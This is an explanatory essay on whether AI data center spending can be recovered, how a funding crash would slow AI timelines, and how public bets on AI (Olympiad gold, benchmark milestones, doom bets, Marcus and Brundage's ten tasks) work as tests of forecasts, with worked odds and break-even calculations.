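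Suppose companies spend $500 billion on data centers that last five years, and keep half of the revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. This 50% is their margin before depreciation, the yearly loss in the equipment's value. To recover the cost C over n years at a margin m, they need yearly revenue of

R = C / (n × m) = $500 billion / (5 × 0.5) = $200 billion.

At that level they only get their money back. If investors also want a yearly return r, the requirement rises to

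R = (C / m) × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

| Assumptions | Yearly revenue to recover the cost | Yearly revenue for a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, 50% margin | $200 billion | $264 billion |
| Six years, 50% margin | $167 billion | $230 billion |
| Three years, 50% margin | $333 billion | $402 billion |
| Five years, 30% margin | $333 billion | $440 billion |
| Five years, 50% margin, idle for the first year | $250 billion | $347 billion |

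Google's accounts suggest that five years is somewhat short. The company expects its servers to last six years and its data center buildings seven to 40, and it spends about 65% of its budget on servers and networking. With that mix, and assuming buildings last 20 years, $500 billion would require only about $126 billion a year. But a server can still work after customers stop paying much for it. Joel Blit, an economist quoted by HeadTopics, expects many users to choose slightly older, cheaper models as AI becomes more efficient. This would reduce the margin.

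On the first row's assumptions, the four largest companies would need about $290 billion of extra revenue a year to recover their 2026 spending alone. If they spent the same amount every year, they would eventually need extra revenue of twice their yearly spending, or about $1.46 trillion a year. This long-run figure doesn't depend on how long data centers last, because if they last longer, each one needs to earn less per year but more of them are in use at once.

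OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year, though the four companies also use their data centers for search, advertising and other cloud customers. At a 50% margin, AI sales of $1 trillion a year, where the more modest growth curve levels off, could not cover spending at the 2026 level indefinitely, but sales of $40 trillion easily could. A crash could therefore happen even if AI is useful, if sales are smaller or grow more slowly than the builders expect.

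### Arguments for and against a crash

Much of the money for AI now has to come from investors and lenders who can refuse to provide it. In November 2025, HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of funds by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI itself forecasts using up a large part of that amount in 2028 alone. Borrowing has also become expensive for weaker companies. CNA reports that bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were yielding almost 18%. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest data center builders to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

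Trouble at one company could also spread. Oracle has $664 billion of contracted future revenue, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. These contracts may not protect it in a downturn, because one of the customers is OpenAI, which can pay only if it keeps raising money. If OpenAI failed to, Oracle would still have to pay for its data centers, but with less income. In early 2025, Remmelt Ellen, who has a public bet with Marcus Abramovitch on an AI crash, was already warning people to prepare for one.

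The best argument against a crash is that customers are still buying. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73% expected to raise it. Amazon's cloud business grew 37% in its latest quarter, its fastest growth in more than four years. The survey came before the sell-off, though, and even if customers spend more, they may not spend enough to cover what the builders have invested.

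The largest builders also say they are able and willing to keep spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity was there now and Amazon could fund its plan. This fits the short-timeline prediction that companies will spend ahead of sales, but also an ordinary investment boom in which each company is afraid to be the first to stop.

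A sharp fall in spending looks much more likely among startups and the companies that rent chips to them than at Amazon or Microsoft. Startups and their chip suppliers depend on new money, while Amazon and Microsoft can pay for a lot of construction from their existing businesses. A moderate cut by the largest companies would still affect total spending more, because they do most of the building.

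### How a crash would change the timelines

Investment pays for the chips AI companies use to train models and run experiments, so it causes progress as well as reflecting expectations about it. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. Dean expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4x a year, because the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25x and the company's share of it 1.5x.

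Suppose that a crash stops the world's stock from growing but the leading company still increases its share as planned. Its computing power now grows 1.5x a year. Since 1.5³ is about 3.4, it takes three years to make the gain that it used to make in one. If algorithms improve as before, overall progress falls to

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3

of its former pace, and a milestone that was 24 months away is now 36 months away. If the company can't afford a larger share either, progress falls to half its former pace and the wait doubles to 48 months. The delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, or shorter, if AI becomes good enough at research to find large improvements without many more chips.

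Even a milder slowdown makes a difference. The AI Futures Project moved its early-2026 estimate of the takeoff period back by up to a year to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

A crash would take time to reduce the supply of chips. Anthropic recently signed a lease for a data center in Nova Scotia that should be ready in late 2027, and companies elsewhere have already ordered or installed much of next year's equipment. Chips also keep working if their owner goes bankrupt, and a buyer might get them cheaply. A crash in early 2027 would therefore reduce computing power mostly from 2028 onward. The AI Futures Project predicted in its November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If that is right, the reduction would come too late to delay it much.

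Companies might change how they use their chips much sooner. Dean projects that the leading company will cut the share of its computing power that serves customers from 28% in 2026 to 13% by late 2027, and raise the share for research experiments from 6% to 35%. A company short of cash would probably have to do the opposite. One reader of *Finance and AI Timelines* doubted that investors could force this on OpenAI, because Altman had already prevailed over a board that tried to remove him. But investors can refuse to give the company more money even if they don't control it.

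This makes it hard to use a crash as a test of the two views. CNA attributed the November sell-off partly to inflation, new tariffs and the prospect of stricter regulation after the midterm elections, and Irish Times sources stressed higher interest rates. None of these is evidence about whether AI can automate research. If these pressures led companies to build fewer data centers, advanced AI would probably arrive later, and the gradualists' predicted dates would seem more accurate even if gradualists had misjudged the technology. A deliberate slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September, could have the same effect.

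## How a public bet works as a test

A bet pays out on what happens, whatever the cause. If high interest rates stopped companies from building data centers, someone who bet on an AI crash would win, even if they expected the crash because they thought AI was useless. Bettors therefore have to choose an observable event in advance to stand in for their disagreement, and the result can't be more informative than that choice.

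### The parts of a bet

The economist Bryan Caplan expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. Caplan calls this description of their disagreement "vague poetry". The two spent about a month turning the disagreement into the bet Caplan describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

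Karnofsky claims that something extreme will happen to the economy, which the bet defines as world output of at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, in some year up to the end of 2044. He stakes $1,000 against Caplan's $5,000, and both amounts rise with consumer prices. The loser has three months to pay. If either man dies before the bet is settled, nobody pays, but a backup judge still names a winner.

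Unusually, the two agreed to go by actual output rather than official figures, in case AI systems produce a great deal that no country counts. Caplan himself will judge whether output plausibly crossed a threshold, though most bettors wouldn't rely so much on an opponent's honesty. The 4-to-1 *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) instead uses a government data series and leaves only disputes to a neutral third party. An official series leaves less to argue about, but it can miss what the bettors care about.

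### What the odds imply

Suppose a believer in fast AI progress risks a dollars to win b dollars if some event happens. If the believer gives the event probability p, the expected gain is

p × b − (1 − p) × a.

This is zero when

p = a / (a + b),

which is the bet's implied probability. Someone who risks $1 to win $4 breaks even at 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Karnofsky breaks even at 1/6, or about 17%.

The doubter on the other side risks b to win a, and breaks even at the same probability. If the doubter gives the event probability q, both sides expect to gain only when

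q < a / (a + b) < p.

For example, if the believer gives the event a 40% chance, the doubter gives it 5%, and the believer stakes $1 against the doubter's $4, the believer expects to gain 0.4 × $4 − 0.6 × $1 = $1, and the doubter expects to gain 0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $4 = $0.75. They could agree on any odds with an implied probability between 5% and 40%. The odds they settle on depend on bargaining, so an outsider can't infer either side's probability from them. A believer who gave the event a 21% chance and one who gave it 99% would both accept 4 to 1.

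If both sides give an event the same probability, they can't bet on it, however much they disagree about everything else. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem in 2021, and so did the *AI 2027* team and its critics at their workshop in 2025. When a gradualist loses a bet by predicting too low a benchmark score, the loss is evidence against gradualism only if gradualism was the reason for the low prediction. The strength of the evidence also depends on how far apart the two probabilities were, and forecasters can measure it in bits.

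### Why a believer may refuse good odds

Money may be worth less after AI has transformed the economy. If everyone becomes much richer, a few thousand dollars will make little difference to the winner. A believer who wants to spend the winnings on making AI safer may value them even less, because companies and governments may already have made the important decisions. Let v be the value of a dollar in the world where the believer wins, compared with its value in the world where the believer loses. The break-even probability is then

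p = a / (a + v × b).

The table applies this to the bet of $1 to win $4.

| Value of a dollar if the believer wins | Break-even probability | Winnings that would restore a 20% break-even |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | $4 |
| A third as much | 43% | $12 |
| A tenth as much | 71% | $40 |
| Nothing | 100% | No amount |

A believer who gives the event a 40% chance should refuse 4-to-1 odds if money would be worth only a third as much to them after the event, because the break-even probability is then 1/(1 + 4/3), or about 43%.

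The doubter's calculation changes too, because a doubter who loses pays in dollars that have lost much of their value. In *Should you announce your bets publicly?*, Erdil (2023) explains that he could accept the doubter's side of a 4-to-1 bet on explosive growth as insurance against the growth not arriving, even if he thought it 50% likely to arrive. By the formula, this makes sense for anyone who would value a dollar less than a quarter as much in the richer world. So a bet at 4-to-1 odds doesn't show that one side puts the probability of explosive growth above 20% and the other puts it below.

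The adjustment can also go the other way. A programmer who might lose her job to AI would need money more if that happened. If a dollar were then worth twice as much to her, she would break even at 11%. The blogger Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, argues that a bet which offsets a risk someone already faces may not reveal what they believe.

Delay is a problem when bettors leave their stakes with a third party. If the money could have earned 5% a year after inflation, $1 would have grown to $1.41 over seven years, and the believer's break-even rises from 20% to 28%. The doubter hands over $4 and can get back at most $5, a gain of 25%, when investing the money would have gained 41%, so even a doubter who was certain of winning should refuse. The bettors in *Bets on an Extreme Future* avoided this problem by setting the stake at whatever $3,000 invested in an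 American stock index fund would be worth at the end. If AI made share prices soar, such a stake would also make up for some of the fall in the value of money.

When nobody pays until the end, the loser may default. If the believer risks $1 to win $4 and thinks a losing doubter would pay 80% of the time, the believer's break-even probability is 1/(1 + 0.8 × 4), or 24%. If money would also be worth only a third as much to the believer after a win, it is 48%. The economist Scott Sumner explained on Econlib in 2024 why he doesn't bet. He pointed out that he knows he would pay but can't know whether a stranger would, which makes any bet worse for him than its stated odds.

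Most people also dislike risking a large part of their wealth. Economists often model this by assuming that every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Under that assumption, a believer with wealth W breaks even at

p = ln(W / (W − a)) / ln((W + b) / (W − a)).

If the believer has $10,000 and risks $1,000 to win $4,000, the break-even probability is 24%, not 20%. A doubter with the same wealth would take the other side only after estimating the event's probability at below 16%. Two people who put the probability at 22% and 18% could agree on a bet of a few dollars but would both turn this one down. Smaller stakes solve the problem but make the bet a weaker sign of conviction.

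Sumner's other reasons for not betting have nothing to do with probabilities. He dislikes the hassle, feels bad when he wins money from a friend, and would want to consult his wife before risking a large sum. He could sincerely believe a prediction and still refuse to bet on it.

### Bets on the end of the world

An ordinary bet can't work if the believer is predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Instead, the doubter usually pays at the start, and if humanity survives, the believer later repays the money with a premium.

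The best-known bet of this kind, which is still open, is between Caplan and Yudkowsky (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended while any biological humans live on the Earth's surface. If either man dies, his heirs take over his side, but Yudkowsky's heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

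Suppose in general that the doubter pays $1 and is due k dollars after n years, and could have earned a real return of r a year elsewhere. The doubter breaks even when the chance of repayment is

(1 + r)^n / k.

Doubling money in 13 years takes a real return of about 5.5% a year. Caplan therefore regards the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. If he could have earned only 2% elsewhere, he needed a 65% chance of repayment to break even. Someone who thought AI had a 30% chance of ending the world could have taken his side, provided they trusted Yudkowsky to pay.

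We can infer even less from Yudkowsky's side of the bet. Sumner asked in a comment how the deal differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends either. A believer who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that instead, however likely they think the end is. Yudkowsky replied that the bet was not necessarily a strong statement of belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he said half-jokingly that he wanted Caplan's record on the side of the world's survival.

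*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger bet on similar lines. Most of Vasco Grilo's donations had gone to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to favour animal welfare and made the bet to raise more money for it. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Greg Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo gave 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a campaign to halt AI development that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay 20,000 euros, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The payment is due in January 2028, so this bet is open too.

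Grilo assumed that he could have earned 5% a year in shares, which would have multiplied his money by 1.20 over the 3.67 years of the bet. Colbourn was to repay him twice what he paid, so Grilo needed to expect at least 1.20/2, or 60%, of the repayment. He expected about 90% of it, and saw default as by far the larger risk because he thought extinction extremely unlikely. Ignoring interest, Colbourn would break even at a 50% chance of extinction, and he put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%.

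One commenter called the bet a bad one even for someone with Colbourn's beliefs, because he could have borrowed 10,000 euros, given it to PauseAI and repaid about 15,000. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year. But his main reason for betting was to show how seriously he took the danger. He also thought PauseAI could do far more good with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028. Because he was partly paying for publicity, the terms are a poor guide to how likely he thought the danger was.

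Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000, but he had trouble guaranteeing that he would pay. He had heard that a contract with his house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable. Locking up the repayment in advance would defeat the purpose, because a believer who can set aside $2 to receive $1 could donate the dollar without betting. In a smaller deal, bruce had Colbourn promise the repayments as gifts due only if more than a billion people are alive (bruce, 2025, *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*). In 2026 Colbourn also accepted a bet with Caplan on the same terms as Yudkowsky's, but with more money and less time (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

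| Doubter and believer | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives | Due | Real interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 in 2017 | $200 | January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 | January 2028 | about 21% |
| bruce and Colbourn | $5,000 in 2025 | $3,125 and $4,375 | July 2026 and January 2028 | about 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 in 2026 | $500 | January 2030 | at least 19% |

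The amounts owed rise with inflation. Colbourn's three deals cost him roughly four times as much interest as Yudkowsky's, mostly because the repayments come sooner.

Caplan says he has never met anyone who feared AI doom and claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. He thinks they would if they took their view seriously. But a person who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving still has to plan for repaying the debt. Many would also rather spend money on preventing the disaster, as Colbourn did, than on enjoying the time before it. Tyler Cowen, another economist, suggests in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that people who fear AI doom should buy options that gain value when share prices fall.

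### Arguments for and against public betting

In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model favoured Barack Obama for re-election, offered one of his critics a bet. The public editor of the New York Times, which published Silver's blog, thought this was inappropriate. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in the Marginal Revolution post *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He argued that betting costs people more when they don't believe what they say, so a willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He also answered the worry that a bet would give Silver a stake in the result. If Silver trusted his model, he should be willing to take either side at the odds it implied, and a coin toss could decide which.

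Caplan (Econlib, 2021) argued more broadly that betting forces people to say exactly what they mean and makes it costly to be wrong, and that a long record of wins is a strong sign of good judgment. One of Sumner's readers added that friends who try to write down terms often discover that they don't disagree. Caplan also thinks that people who refuse all bets know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. Sumner's reasons for refusing are a good answer to that last claim, but they don't address the rest of Caplan's argument.

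Losing a bet hurts a rich person less than a poor one. A $10,000 loss is a tenth of the savings of someone with $100,000, but a thousandth of the savings of someone with $10 million. Erdil worries that public betting could become a status contest in which people take the richest bettors most seriously, and the bettors treat their losses as a business expense. He recommends betting anonymously, so that nobody can use a bet to advertise a cause. However, anonymity would also remove the public record that Caplan values.

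Willingness to bet also doesn't show whether a sincere forecast is right. Tabarrok recalled his old line in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), but he didn't think either side of that bet was bluffing, even though one of them will be wrong.

A long record helps only if the bets were hard to win. Caplan expected to reach 22 wins out of 22 in January 2021. A reader objected that Caplan mostly bets that nothing dramatic will happen, against people who give him even odds. Someone who took only bets with a 95% chance of success would win all 22 about a third of the time. Such a record shows that the opponents were overconfident, but it shows much less about how the winner would do against well-informed opponents or when something dramatic happens.

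Negotiation can also produce terms that don't closely match the original dispute. Remmelt Ellen, who expects AI companies' losses to drive investors away, wrote under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that the bet's revenue criteria were a compromise and captured his view only indirectly. Karnofsky's bet has a similar weakness, since he could win it if a nuclear war halved world output, even if AI played no part.

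The result of a single bet can prove little, as a famous bet from 1980 shows. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who feared that population growth would exhaust natural resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, after inflation. All five became cheaper, and many writers have treated Simon's win as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) repeated the bet for all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61% of them. *Better lucky than good* (2022), which based its analysis on what the two men could have known in 1980, likewise found that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his metals carefully.

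Those 98 periods overlap, so they contain only about ten decades of independent evidence. An earlier study of ten separate decades found that Simon would have won five. Even a century of prices therefore leaves it unclear who had the better side of the bet. Metal prices also depend on recessions, wars and cartels, so a clear answer would still have settled only part of the argument about scarcity.

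## Bets on what AI systems can do

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students. They had almost no trend to extrapolate from, whereas Simon and Ehrlich could consult a long record of metal prices.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad solve three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day, and each problem is worth seven points. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano at first ruled this out. After looking at past problems and the scores needed for medals, he raised his estimate to 8%, because in some years a contestant can win gold by solving four or five fairly mechanical problems.

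Christiano was more confident about hard problems, and gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The hardest is usually problem 6, but some kinds of problem are easier for machines than for people. He would therefore use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

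The two men staked reputation instead of money, and Christiano proposed to keep score in bits. If one person gives an event probability p and another gives it q, the first gains log₂(p/q) bits on the second when it happens, and log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) when it doesn't. A negative result means the second person gains. With Yudkowsky at 16% and Christiano at 8%, the possible scores were:

- gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky
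- no gold: log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano.

One bit means that someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have deserved only 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. The difference is fair because both men thought a gold medal unlikely.

Bets like this one separate two forecasters very slowly. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain

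0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits,

so it would take about 67 independent bets of this kind before an observer could expect to favor him by ten to one. Christiano invited him to name a higher probability, which would have raised the stakes on both sides. At 50%, a gold medal would have earned Yudkowsky 2.6 bits, and its absence would have earned Christiano 0.9. After they corresponded, Christiano took the figure as exactly 16%.

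A commenter thought that even doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's views would be far too much, since neither man had studied the question closely. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared conclusions each had reached after a few hours' thought and that it was reasonable not to change one's opinion of either man very much.

### The 2025 contest

Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, though some took them days. They even solved problem 6, which was algebra that year. A trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on Manifold, thought they had arguably been lucky with that problem. The systems failed to solve problem 3, on combinatorics, which was the hardest of 2024 under Christiano's rule.

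Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in a Manifold comment what would make him concede. Developers had to finish the AI before the contest and leave it unchanged once they had seen the problems. It had to work within the contestants' time limit and solve enough problems completely to win gold. A company could grade its own answers if the result looked defensible, but it couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. Traders gave gold about a 45% chance at the time.

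OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42, just enough for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, and its model had solved the same five problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the company's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

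Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. A gold medal in July satisfied both versions of the terms. Manifold's market required only that either man acknowledge the result, and a reader of Christiano's original post reported that the market had resolved to "yes", with Christiano confirming.

Neither company's model solved problem 6, so Christiano was right about the hardest problem. This did not improve his record relative to Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky had not given a probability for that problem.

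### Faster or more abrupt

Christiano had also written down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. The second change implies how strongly he connected the two events. If he gave gold an 8% chance and would then put a hard takeoff at 50%, he gave a 4% chance to both happening. The chance of gold was therefore

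0.04/0.30 ≈ 13%

if a hard takeoff was coming, and

0.04/0.70 ≈ 6%

if it wasn't. On his view, gold was more than twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff, but unlikely in either.

His reason was that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than steady scaling of models does. He said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and didn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He also thought the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because companies had invested so little in proving theorems.

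The results look fairly gradual. AI solved four problems in 2024 and five in 2025. In 2026 several systems got full marks, as Ajeya Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). One more problem each year is about as smooth as progress on a six-problem exam can be. But these totals leave out some of the improvement, because the 2024 systems were specialized and slow, while the 2025 winners were language models that kept to the time limit.

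The totals also depend on which problems the organizers chose. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 the ratings were 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50, and Chen has rated only two other Olympiad problems since 2000 as high as 50. AI had already solved harder problems than the first five. In May, Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30, and the year before, DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. So solving the first five required no new ability, and failing to solve the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

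Epoch AI saw one real advance, in reliability. Each model produced five long proofs without a logical gap, though it could submit only one answer to each problem. Computers can't automatically check proofs written in ordinary language, so this reliability might carry over to other work that is hard to check.

A former Olympiad medalist anticipated much of this in a 2022 comment. He pointed out that the five easiest problems of 2015 were all of types that suit a machine, so a specialized program could have scored 35 points with no hope of solving the sixth. He was right that a system could win gold without solving the hardest problem, although the systems that did so in 2025 were general language models.

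The result is much better evidence for faster progress than for abrupt progress. Christiano wrote before the contest that AI's public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. People also didn't need Yudkowsky's theory to foresee the result. Soon after the Manifold market opened in 2022, one trader bet the price down from 58% to 40%. A forecaster who stayed at 40% would have scored 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky.

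### The 2022 offer to believers in short timelines

In April 2022, a LessWrong post estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI safety, to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* by offering to bet up to $1,000 against this view.

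Two bettors listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by a set date. Others could bet against them at even odds for 1 January 2026, or at 3 to 1 in the pair's favor for 1 January 2030. On the odds alone, a person should have accepted if they thought there was at least a 50% chance that two or more milestones would occur by the 2026 deadline, or at least a 75% chance by the 2030 deadline.

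| Milestone | Standing |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Met by 2025 |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met by 2025 |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS benchmark, at the first attempt | Met by 2025 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or costing $1 billion | Unclear, because companies rarely publish costs |
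| A robot that reliably loads, runs and empties a dishwasher at nearly human speed | Not met by 2025 |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not met by 2025 |

The standings for the benchmarks and the two physical tasks come from a LessWrong reader who tallied them about three years later. The terms exclude models that had seen the test questions in training. In 2024 another reader cited evidence that this had happened with MATH, though others doubted that the evidence was conclusive. Even without MATH, the Olympiad and any one of the other benchmarks would have been enough to lose the bet before the 2026 deadline.

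Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against the pair's $500 on the 2026 date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 date. Several readers thought the terms didn't challenge the original post, since someone who gave danger a 30% chance wouldn't necessarily give anything a 75% chance. The reply was that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so someone who expected early AGI should find them far more likely.

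The terms favored believers more than they appeared to, because a believer would win if any two of seven events happened. If the events were independent and equally likely, each would need only a 23% chance of happening for the 2026 bet to be fair, and a 34% chance for the 2030 bet. General progress in AI makes several of the events more likely at once, so the real break-even probabilities were probably somewhat higher.

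Barnett thought from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, and took it because of the odds. He changed his estimates in June 2022, when Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH. He then gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet. At those probabilities, he could no longer expect a gain from either bet.

He also downloaded the MATH problems for the first time and found that many required only simple calculation. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model even then. He concluded mainly that the test was easier than he had believed, rather than that AI was better at mathematics.

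In a later review, he found similar mistakes in almost every milestone. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Incorrect programs could pass the tests in APPS. Spending on training had been growing fast enough to reach $1 billion before the deadline if the trend continued. Most human drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in their lives, so he no longer considered that a long distance for a car. He stood by only the dishwashing prediction.

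Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he had not yet lost. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He expected to lose eventually, and thought that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality. He had also complained that people were declaring victory early, and he didn't look forward to years of it. Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December 2023, and the note recording his concession doesn't include a reason.

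One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the view he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay the effects of impressive software.

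This reply is reasonable, because the bet could refute short timelines more easily than it could confirm them. If AI had failed nearly every test by 2030, it would have been hard to claim that AGI was close. Passing a few tests shows only that one obstacle is gone. Even a failure would not have convinced everyone, since some readers thought an AI could take over the world before any robot could put away the dishes.

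### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on much broader tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms, which they agreed on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

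Brundage is staking $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. He and Marcus warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from these odds. They also promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. This makes the 91% a rougher guide to Brundage's confidence than it would be in a bet for cash.

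A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. An AI doesn't need to have done a task already, as long as the judges conclude that it could at a modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The two men added this rule because a company might never attempt a task that has no commercial value. The terms allow some adaptation to each task, but not ten entirely separate systems.

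The standings below are estimates, since the judges will not rule until after 2027.

| Task | Probable standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it | Likely feasible |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it implies | Likely feasible |
| Write biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without obvious inventions | Likely feasible |
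| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Doubtful |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Likely feasible |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Close, depending on how strictly judges read "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | Not yet |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Not yet |
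| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Likely feasible |

AI has made progress on these tasks since 2025. That year, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by December. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged him correct and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The budget helps with biographies and legal briefs because an AI can spend a lot of computing time checking every name and citation against a source.

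AI has progressed fastest in mathematics. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally verified proofs or counterexamples, and they have since solved much more famous problems. This makes the last task look well within reach, although the judges will require 20 successes out of 20 on papers from different fields. For the Nobel-caliber task, the judges would have to decide whether a great theorem counts as a scientific discovery and how much human direction to allow.

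The evidence on video games is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and a month later Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. But both games are old, and the models may have read some of the many guides to them. On *Slay the Spire*, a card game, agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a harder one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI also struggled to learn a complex board game from experience. Newer models may have improved on these results.

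Writing is the largest obstacle for Brundage. In August, Cotra still thought AI agents wrote so poorly that they might not be able to get a mathematics paper into a top journal on their own. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, AI must complete all eight other tasks for Brundage to win. Even if each task had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all eight would be only 43%. One reader of the original post thought Marcus had got a good deal, because most people fall far short of Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel standards.

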